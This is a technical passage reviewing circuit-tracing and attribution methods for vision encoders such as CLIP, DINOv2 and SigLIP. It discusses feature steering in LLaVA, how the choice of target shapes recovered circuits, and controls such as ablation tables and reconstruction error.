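Changing a feature inside the encoder and measuring the language model's answer gives more direct evidence that the answer depends on that feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's patch tokens from layer 22 and inserted it between CLIP and the language model in LLaVA-1.5. They then set one feature to a fixed value at every image token and left the language model unchanged.

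When LLaVA was given a white picture and asked for a short love poem, raising a pencil feature made it write a poem about pencils. Setting features for knives or laptops to negative values made it omit those objects from its descriptions, though it still named other objects correctly.

The team also asked LLaVA to describe pictures in one word while they set one feature at a time to 100. They measured the CLIP similarity between the answer and the 16 pictures that activate the feature most:

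| Input | Feature unchanged | Feature set to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| White picture, 1,000 features | 0.212 | 0.259 |
| 1,000 ImageNet pictures, 10 features | 0.211 | 0.263 |

For comparison, ImageNet pictures scored 0.283 with their correct class names and 0.185 with random ones. Steering raised the similarity by about half that difference.

The results show that changes along these directions can alter LLaVA's answers predictably, but not that the features have the same effect at normal strength, because a value of 100 at every token may be far outside the usual range. One can test a traced circuit by setting a feature to zero, or to its average, at the patches where it fired and comparing the change in $y$ with the graph's prediction.

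In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) added single feature vectors halfway through the encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3, with a white picture as input, and asked the language model what it saw. To control for arbitrary disturbances, they also added random vectors of the same length, which produced much worse descriptions of the features.

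A feature's effect on the language model also differed from what its strongest example pictures suggested. The team compared descriptions based on heat maps of those pictures with descriptions produced by steering, looking at 300 features where the two differed most in how well they matched the active image regions. For over 40% of these features, the heat-map description named an animal while steering pointed to the background. One feature's examples suggested a bird on a branch, but steering produced a description of branches with berries.

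Steering CLIP's class scores may miss features that affect a downstream model. Features that had no clear effect on CLIP's output in the tests by Joseph and colleagues could still affect LLaVA, which takes patch tokens that the class scores use only indirectly.

### What belongs to the encoder and what to the reader

A downstream target is the right choice for explaining a deployed chatbot because it credits encoder features in proportion to how much the chatbot uses them. But the resulting circuit also depends on the language model. A feature can be missing because SigLIP didn't compute it, because the language model didn't use it, or because two of its effects cancelled later in the computation.

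Gemma 3 is well suited to measuring the language model's effect on attribution. Its 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions share one frozen encoder, so for the same picture, the encoder's features and edges are identical and only the seeds differ. Ferrando and colleagues found that larger language models gave better descriptions of the same encoder features. The larger models may use the features differently, or they may just be better at describing them. Comparing the models' seed vectors would help distinguish these explanations.

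The division isn't available in every model. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 12B takes pixel patches directly, without a separate encoder, while the larger Gemma 4 26B-A4B still has one.

### Tracing in two stages

To separate the two parts, one can first find the directions in the encoder's output that the language model uses, then trace each direction through the encoder. For the first stage, one collects target vectors $w_n$ from many pictures and questions and computes

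$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n w_n^{\top}.$$

The eigenvectors of $C$ with the largest eigenvalues, $u_1, u_2, \dots$, are the directions along which small changes in the encoder's output affect the chosen answers most. The second stage traces $u_k \cdot z_p$, an ordinary linear target at patch $p$. This trace includes neither a question nor the language model, although both helped determine the directions.

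To return to a particular question, one writes its target vector as

$$w_p \approx \sum_k c_{pk}\,u_k, \qquad c_{pk} = u_k \cdot w_p,$$

and adds up the traces with these coefficients. Suppose the features A, B and C from the earlier example are active at one patch, where they add $(2,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ to the encoder's output, and the two directions are the coordinates:

| Feature | First direction | Second direction | Question with coefficients 1 and −1 | Question with coefficients 0.5 and 1 |
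|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |

A direct trace from the first question would omit C. The two-stage trace shows that the encoder writes C to both directions and that the language model subtracts one from the other.

Eigenvectors have to be perpendicular, so a single one may mix several concepts. An alternative is to take features from a sparse autoencoder at the readout site, select those whose removal changes the language model's answers, and trace each selected feature's input back through the encoder. These features are easier to interpret than eigenvectors, and the removal test gives causal evidence that the language model uses them. However, this method misses anything the language model uses that no feature represents.

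For the six-fingered hand, one could look for a direction that Gemma 3 uses when it counts objects correctly, then check whether SigLIP's output for the hand moves along it. If it does, the language model probably failed to use the information. If it doesn't, the encoder is more likely at fault, but this conclusion is weaker because a direction found from groups of three or four objects may not apply to six fingers.

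## How the recovered circuit changes with the target

Few studies have traced an image encoder from more than one target. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues) comes closest to a direct comparison. It traces CLIP from text and DINOv2 from two targets built from images. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the DINOv2 features used by heads for three tasks, but does not trace circuits.

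### Tracing abstract concepts in icons

Ding and colleagues wanted to know how an encoder recognises a concept with no fixed appearance, such as "angry". They suspected that it relies on concrete stand-ins, such as fire or a frowning face, a relation that linguists call metonymy. They chose 1,355 words that people rate as fairly abstract but easy to picture, and collected 269,610 icons for them, about 200 per word. They then traced circuits for 3,000 icons: 1,000 without the concept's written name, 1,000 consisting mainly of the name, and 1,000 combining the name with a picture.

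The team trained a transcoder with 49,152 features on ImageNet for every layer of the two encoders, OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 and DINOv2-base. Individually, the transcoders closely matched the original MLP outputs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.973 for CLIP and 0.995 for DINOv2. Errors built up when the team replaced all twelve MLPs, lowering the embedding cosines to the 0.923 and 0.968 mentioned earlier. In CLIP, this replacement lowered the share of icons with the right concept ranked first only from 74.3% to 72.9%, but it changed the top-ranked concept for 9.8% of icons.

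To name the features, the team had a language model, GPT-5-nano, mark which words from a list applied to each icon, then correlated these marks with the features' activations. Each word also has an automatically assigned type: perceptual (colours and shapes), object, abstract or textual. These types matched the human annotators' majority choice for 84.6% of the 319 words that had one.

The edge weights derived in the paper follow the residual stream and contain no attention term. Image information reaches CLIP's class token only through attention, so a graph built with these weights can credit patch features whose output the class token never received. The graphs also have no error nodes.

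### Two targets for DINOv2

For CLIP, the target is the cosine between the icon's embedding and the concept's text vector. This is a single-class score, so it includes the component that all concepts share. DINOv2 has no text vectors, and Ding and colleagues replaced them in two ways. One target is the cosine with a class prototype, $s_c^{\text{proto}} = \cos(e, \mu_c)$, where $\mu_c$ is the average embedding of the concept's icons. The other is the cosine with a sum of transcoder outputs:

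$$u_c = \sum_{i \in I_c} a_i\, f_{\text{dec}}^{\,i}, \qquad s_c^{\text{sum}} = \cos(e, u_c).$$

Here $I_c$ is the set of features most strongly associated with concept $c$, and $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ on the icon being explained. Unlike the prototype, $u_c$ changes from icon to icon.

The feature sum is partly circular. Treat $u_c$ as fixed and ignore the normalisation. A last-layer feature in $I_c$ then receives credit in proportion to

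$$a_i\, f_{\text{dec}}^{\,i} \cdot u_c = \|a_i f_{\text{dec}}^{\,i}\|^2 + \sum_{j \in I_c,\; j \neq i} a_i a_j\, f_{\text{dec}}^{\,i} \cdot f_{\text{dec}}^{\,j}.$$

The first term is the feature's agreement with itself. The earlier example, where features A, B and C add $(2,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ to the embedding, shows the effect:

| Feature chosen for the target | $u_c$ | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
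|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The chosen feature always ranks first or ties for first, and would even if it were picked at random. A high rank for "fire" in a circuit traced this way is therefore weak evidence that fire matters for recognising "angry", because their association helped define the target. The earlier part of the circuit is more informative because it shows which features produced the chosen ones.

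Replacing $a_i$ with the feature's average activation on other icons of the same concept would remove the dependence on the icon being explained. The target would then resemble a prototype restricted to features associated with the concept. The printed formula also compares $e$, which has passed through the final normalisation, with decoder vectors that have not. The cosine can be computed because both have the same number of entries in DINOv2-base, but the normalisation's gains affect only $e$.

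### What changed between CLIP and DINOv2

In CLIP, the MassFlow rule, which passes credit back along positive edges, assigned most of the credit to early and middle layers. Credit peaked in the first two layers and again in the fifth and sixth, then fell sharply after the seventh. Perceptual features had the largest share throughout, but the shares of the other types grew with depth. DINOv2 showed broadly the same pattern with both of its targets. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that the pattern is not specific to CLIP's text target.

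Similar layer profiles are weak evidence of similar circuits, however. Suppose one target has a positive edge only from a late feature G, another has one only from a late feature H, and an early feature D supplies all the positive input to both G and H. MassFlow assigns 1 to the late layer and 1 to the early layer for each target. The profiles are identical, but the circuits share only D. Since the edges between features don't depend on the target, some convergence of this kind is likely in any encoder.

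CLIP and DINOv2 differed most clearly on written words. When an icon contained the concept's name, many of CLIP's paths ran from perceptual features to textual ones, and these paths formed their own cluster in the group of icons that were mostly text. Textual features were much less dominant in DINOv2 under both targets. The team attributes this to training, since DINOv2 learned from images alone while CLIP learned to match images with captions.

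That explanation is plausible, but the comparison changes both the encoder and the target. The CLIP target is the text vector of a word, and CLIP places pictures of a written word close to that vector. The DINOv2 prototype averages icons, and 97% of the icons in the collection don't contain the concept's name. Even if all 3,735 icons that are mostly text belonged to the 100 concepts chosen for that group, each concept would have only about 37 of them among its roughly 200 icons. If the team averaged all of a concept's icons, the prototype points mainly towards pictures without writing, so text features would get little credit even if DINOv2 had good ones.

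Separating the two explanations takes comparisons that change one thing at a time:

| Comparison | Encoder changes | Type of target changes | In the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text and DINOv2 prototype | yes | yes | yes |
| DINOv2 prototype and DINOv2 feature sum | no | yes | yes |
| CLIP text and CLIP prototype | no | yes | no |
| CLIP prototype and DINOv2 prototype | yes | no | no |

The third comparison would be the most useful for the question about written words. If the paths through textual features remained when one traced CLIP from prototypes, they would come from the encoder. If they weakened, the text vector would account for at least part of them. Prototypes made only from icons with writing would provide a further check on DINOv2.

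Only the paper's comparison between the two DINOv2 targets isolates the choice of target, and the paper doesn't report node overlap for it. It reports layer profiles and clusters of paths for each target, but these can look alike even when the features differ. The two targets also differ in content as well as in how they are built, since the prototype contains whatever all icons have in common, such as flat colours and plain backgrounds, while the feature sum favours features tied to one concept. Subtracting the average prototype would make the comparison fairer.

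In another check relevant to whether the circuits depend on the target, annotators judged how the word for a high-ranking feature relates to the concept. They found a specific relation for 74.6% of real pairs, compared with 22.9% when the researchers paired the word with a different concept. But the words come from what is visible in the icon, and the designer put fire and a frowning face there to convey "angry". Any active feature labelled "fire" would therefore pass the test, whether or not it belongs to the circuit. Words from equally active features outside the circuit would be a better control.

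The team also compared how important each word is in a circuit with how often it occurs beside the concept's name in captions. The average rank correlation was 0.07, and almost none of the correlations for individual concepts remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The circuits therefore don't simply reproduce common word pairs from the captions.

### Interventions on the CLIP circuits

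Ding and colleagues tested the CLIP circuits by adding random noise to the outputs of features on the strongest paths. They measured how much this raised the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct concept. At the highest noise level, the loss rose by 1.45 when the selected features covered a tenth of the MassFlow budget and by 3.40 when they covered nine tenths. Adding noise to the same number of features outside the circuit raised the loss by at most 0.0058.

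The gap is large, but the control is easy to beat. About 95% of the 589,824 features are inactive on a given icon. The team matched the random features on number and noise level but doesn't mention matching them on activation, so most were probably inactive. If the noise scales with a feature's output, it has no effect on inactive features. A fairer control would use equally active features from the same layers.

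A second experiment tested how well the circuit works without the network's other features. The team kept the circuit intact, disrupted all other features with noise, and then restored them in order of activation. The circuit alone recovered almost none of the original score, no better than a random set of features of the same size. Restoring 3% of the outside features brought the score to 0.50 of the original. Restoring 4% brought it to 0.98, while three control conditions stayed between 0.22 and 0.24.

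The paper doesn't specify what the percentages refer to, so it's unclear how small this addition is. If 4% means 4% of all features outside the circuit, the team restored about 23,600 features, or roughly 80% of those active on an icon. If it means 4% of the active ones, the team restored about 1,200, still seven times the average circuit size of 162 features. On either reading, the circuit leaves out most of the features needed for the score.

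The random-circuit controls support the claim that the real circuit is necessary, but they add less to the first experiment than they seem to. Only features outside the real circuit are restored, so the real circuit's features remain noisy at every step. The failure to recover shows again that noise on these features does great harm. Replacing their outputs with averages would show what happens when their information is removed without adding noise.

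#### The missing temperature

The rises in loss don't fit the formula printed for the probabilities, which applies a softmax directly to the cosines:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(s_c)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k)}, \qquad -\log p_c = \log \sum_k \exp(s_k - s_c).$$

Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so no difference $s_k - s_c$ can change by more than 4, and neither can the loss. The loss could rise by close to 4 only if nearly every cosine went from one extreme to the other.

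With ordinary CLIP scores, the limit is lower. If there are 100 concepts, and the cosine is 0.3 for the right one and 0.2 for each of the others, the loss is 4.51, barely better than the 4.61 of a random guess. The highest possible loss for 100 concepts is 6.60, so the loss can't rise by more than 2.09, and an average rise of 3.40 is impossible. If the right concept's cosine fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the loss would rise by only 0.20.

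With CLIP's usual temperature of 1/100, the same fall raises the loss from 0.004 to 14.6, so the team's software almost certainly applied a temperature that the formula leaves out. The omission doesn't change the circuits, because MassFlow is unaffected by the target's scale, but it matters for interpreting the interventions. At a temperature of 1/100, a rise of 3.40 may require a shift of only 0.034 between the right concept's cosine and those of its rivals. Reporting the change in the cosine, or in its margin over the nearest rival, would avoid the ambiguity.

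The loss also depends only on differences between cosines, while the graph explains a single cosine. The component that all concepts share therefore affects the graph but not the loss.

### Three heads on one encoder

Fel and colleagues come closer to isolating the target. They used one encoder, DINOv2-base, and one sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features trained on its output tokens, with 8 features active per token. They then compared linear heads for ImageNet classification, for segmentation (which labels the parts of a picture) and for depth (which estimates how far away they are). For a head with weight vector $w_c$ for output $c$, the importance of feature $i$ is

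$$\mathbb{E}[a_i]\,\big(f_{\text{dec}}^{\,i} \cdot w_c\big),$$

where the average runs over tokens and pictures. This is the first backward step of a trace with a typical activation in place of the activation on one picture.

The heads favoured different features. For several ImageNet classes, the three most important features included what the team calls an "Elsewhere" feature. On a photograph of a rabbit, it fires on the patches around the rabbit but not on the rabbit itself, and it stops firing if the rabbit is removed. The team checked this by masking random parts of the picture 8,000 times, and found that the rabbit's region influenced the feature most. The classification head takes the class token and the average of the patch tokens as input, so it can use evidence from any patch.

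For segmentation, the 50 most important features all fired along object outlines. The depth features mostly fell into three groups, which responded to perspective lines, to shadows and gradual changes in light, and to transitions between sharp and smooth texture. The team identified these groups by blurring, warping and filtering the pictures and recording which features changed.

In an image of a rabbit on grass, an Elsewhere feature's activations and direct attribution lie on the grass, but tracing the feature's input further back through the attribution graph should lead through attention to the rabbit. A researcher who doesn't trace it back could easily and mistakenly conclude that the classifier recognises rabbits by the grass.

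Fel and colleagues write that the tasks use different sets of features, "often with minimal overlap", but they give no figure for the overlap in their text. They also found that classification uses a larger part of the dictionary than the other two tasks, and suggest that this is because its head has a higher rank. A head with 1,000 output vectors can span many more dimensions than one with a few, so a comparison between tasks should use the same number of outputs for each.

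The importance score is higher for features that fire often. A feature that adds 0.1 to an output on every token scores 0.1, while one that adds 5 on one token in a thousand scores 0.005, even though the second may determine the output for the images in which it fires. The score also uses the head's weights directly, so the effects of probe training discussed earlier apply to it too.

The 100 most important features for each task pointed in more similar directions than random features did, which the team interprets as a specialised subspace for each task. Some of this similarity comes from how the features were selected, because features that align with the same few weight vectors tend to align with one another. One could test for this by measuring the similarity of the top 100 features for random weight vectors.

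The results are strong evidence that the features next to the output depend on the task. They don't show how early in the encoder the difference begins, since the autoencoder covers only the final tokens. Outline features and Elsewhere features might both depend on the same earlier features that detect the rabbit.

### A controlled comparison

A direct test would keep the encoder, transcoders and pictures the same and change only the target. In CLIP, one could trace "heron" minus "egret" with text vectors, then with a linear probe, then with class prototypes. All three traces should start from the class token after the last layer, treat the embedding's length the same way, and use the same pruning rule, which keeps a fixed number of features. With DINO, a linear map into CLIP's space can supply the text target.

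The attribution method has to stay the same too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared two methods on language models. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for one method's circuits for two different tasks. If two papers use different methods, the differences between a text circuit from one and a probe circuit from the other could therefore come mostly from the methods.

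#### Cosines between seed vectors

Before tracing a circuit, one can compute the cosine between the seed vectors of two targets. Cosines between the target vectors themselves can be misleading because the final normalisation and the projection change angles. For example, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are perpendicular, but gains of 3 and 1 turn them into $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, whose cosine is 0.8 (leaving out the centring step). The factor $1/\sigma$ affects only a seed's length, so for linear targets at the class token, the cosine between seeds is the same for every image.

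Two seed vectors with a high cosine can still produce different circuits. If both have unit length and their cosine is 0.9, they differ by a vector of length 0.45. The contributions of a feature that adds a unit-length vector can therefore differ by up to 0.45 between the two targets. A feature in a random direction in 768 dimensions typically contributes only about 0.04 to either target, so a difference of 0.45 could move many features across a pruning threshold. If the cosine is 0.99 and the circuits differ a lot, the pruning rule is probably too sensitive. If the cosine is near zero and the circuits are similar, their shared features probably contribute to many targets.

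#### Node overlap and reruns

Chance is too low a baseline for the Jaccard similarity between two sets of features. Two random sets of 162 features from the roughly 29,500 active on an icon would share about one feature. Any two circuits traced on the same picture will share more than that, because both draw on the same strong early features.

A better baseline is how much circuits for the same target vary. In language models, this variation can be large. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports 330 circuits found for one task in GPT-2 under different settings. Of the model's 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, but only 7 appeared in more than 80% of them. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a simpler design, which compares the circuits found from four samples of 1,000 prompts, drawn from a pool of about 10,000.

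Running the same trace twice on one photograph gives the same attribution graph, so something in the construction of the target has to vary. One can build prototypes from two separate halves of the heron pictures, retrain the probe on a new sample, or use another prompt template. To compare circuits combined over many photographs, one can also resample the photographs, as Żukowska and colleagues did when they measured the overlap of 0.6 to 0.8 between reruns.

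Suppose two prompt templates give circuits with a similarity of 0.8, and two halves of the pictures give prototype circuits with a similarity of 0.7. A similarity of 0.68 between a text circuit and a prototype circuit would then be little evidence that the type of target matters, while 0.3 would be much stronger evidence. These comparisons should use the same photographs. Reporting them by layer also helps, because an average over the whole graph could hide a difference that appears only near the output.

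Retraining the transcoders tests another source of variation, but the new features won't correspond one to one with the old ones. Node overlap is therefore meaningful only after matching the two sets of features, for instance by their activations on the same images.

Low overlap also doesn't prove that two circuits work differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares circuits for five kinds of input to a language model. The edges that appeared in at least three of the five circuits recovered, on average, between 99.6% and 103.8% of the full circuits' accuracy. The edges common to all five recovered much less. With several versions of each target, one can extract the features that appear in the circuits for most versions and test whether those features reproduce the target's behaviour.

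#### Ablating every circuit and measuring every target

Overlap counts features but doesn't measure what they do. A more direct test removes each circuit in turn and records the change in every target. The three-feature example shows how such a table works. Under MassFlow, the first coordinate has the circuit A and C, the second has B and C, and the first minus the second has A alone:

| Circuit removed | Change in first coordinate | Change in second coordinate | Change in first minus second |
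|---|---|---|---|
| A and C (first coordinate) | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| B and C (second coordinate) | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| A (first minus second) | −2 | 0 | −2 |

If circuits are specific to their targets, the largest drop in each column should be on the diagonal. In the last column, two circuits tie for the largest drop. Removing the first coordinate's circuit lowers the contrast as much as removing the contrast's own circuit, so measuring only the contrast could not tell the two apart. Any experiment that removes one circuit and measures only the score it was traced from has the same problem.

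Li and Subramani built a table of this kind for six tasks and five language models, including addition and school science questions. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after removing the circuit for task $B$, and $T$ is the number of tasks, they summarise the results by the specificity gap

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B .$$

For circuits of attention heads and whole MLPs, removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the right one. The gap was 0.7 percentage points with one attribution method and 5.4 with the other. For circuits of single MLP neurons, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features, tested on one model, were about as specific as those of neurons. But few of the same neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next, and features were only slightly more consistent.

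This suggests that transcoder features are fine-grained enough to separate targets, but the separation may be weaker in an image encoder. In the language experiments, each task had its own prompts, so the inputs differed as well as the targets. Two targets on the same heron photograph start from the same active features.

It is better to publish the whole table, because an average can also hide the pattern. In the small example, the gap is 1.5 for every target, which hides the tie in the last column. Each column needs its own scale, such as the target's standard deviation across photographs, because a change of 0.02 may be large for a cosine and negligible for a probe's logit. The circuits should also have equal numbers of features in each layer, or removing the largest circuit will tend to do the most damage to every target. As in the layer-removal test, it is better to replace activations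 with their averages than with zeros.

The reverse experiment keeps one circuit and disrupts the rest of the model. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) runs each task's circuit on the other tasks' inputs and measures how well the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) divides that score by the score of the task's own circuit. For image targets, the corresponding ratio would be how much of the text score the prototype's circuit preserves, divided by how much the text circuit preserves. The ratio is meaningless if a circuit preserves almost none of its own score, because the denominator is then close to zero. The recovery experiment on icons suggests this can happen.

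#### Random directions

Like the control probe described earlier, random directions help identify features that appear in the circuit for almost any target. One can trace circuits for 50 random directions on the same photographs, with the same pruning rule and number of features. A feature of the heron circuit that also appears in 45 of these circuits is weak evidence about herons, while a feature that appears in only one is stronger evidence.

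The random directions should resemble real targets. A vector with independent random entries points mostly along directions in which embeddings hardly vary, so its circuit may consist of weak, noisy effects. The difference between the embeddings of two randomly chosen pictures is more realistic. For text targets, one option is a random mixture of class vectors with coefficients that sum to zero, which removes the shared component as a contrast does.

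The ablation table should also include these circuits. If removing the circuit for a random direction lowers the heron score as much as removing the heron circuit does, the heron circuit is not specific, even if its features' labels fit a heron well. The advantage over chance can be modest. In the language-model experiments in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), circuits had an instability score of 0.27 across reasonable choices of method, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. The circuits carried information, but readers need the random circuits' score to judge how much.

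#### Reconstruction error along the target

Two circuits can also differ because the transcoders are more accurate for one target than for the other. High average reconstruction accuracy doesn't rule this out. Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 99 and 1, and the replacement model reproduces the first perfectly but always gives the average value for the second. The model explains 99% of the total variance, but a target equal to the second coordinate has the same value for every picture.

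The error relevant to a target vector $w$ is

$$\rho_w = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(w \cdot \hat e - w \cdot e)^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(w \cdot e)},$$

where $\hat e$ is the embedding from the replacement model without corrections. In the example, $\rho_w$ is 0 for the first coordinate and 1 for the second. A value above 1 means that the replacement model predicts the target worse than a constant would. For contrasts, $w$ should be the difference vector, because errors that are harmless for "heron" and "egret" separately may be as large as the difference between them.

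In the icon study, CLIP's original and replaced embeddings have a cosine of 0.923, which leaves a perpendicular part with a length of 0.38. By the estimate used earlier for linear maps into CLIP's space, a random error of this size would typically change a text score by 0.017, nearly the gap of 0.02 between "heron" and "egret". Real errors are unlikely to be random, so the change along a particular $w$ could be much smaller or several times larger.

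Average explained variance can also be a poor guide to accuracy in results from Chatzoudis and colleagues. They trained several variants of cross-layer transcoder on CLIP's base model with 16-pixel patches. On CIFAR-100, two variants each explained 93.7% of the variance in the MLP outputs. When the team replaced all MLP outputs at every token, one variant reached an accuracy of 62.45% and the other 58.82%, compared with 65.97% for the original model. On ImageNet-100, with 32-pixel patches, the variant that explained slightly less variance (89.8% against 90.0%) was more accurate, at 71.60% against 68.90%. These differences could come from the direction of the errors. They could also come from errors growing from layer to layer, which explained variance doesn't capture here because the team measured it with the original network's activations as input. Computing $\rho_w$ for the class contrasts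 at each stage of replacement would help distinguish these explanations.

A similar check for a single photograph is to compute, for each target, the fraction of total absolute influence that passes through the error nodes of a local replacement model. If error nodes carry 10% of the influence on the text target and 40% on the probe target, the probe's circuit omits far more, and low overlap between the two circuits may come partly from what the transcoders failed to reproduce. Repeating the comparison with larger transcoders would show whether the overlap rises as the errors shrink.
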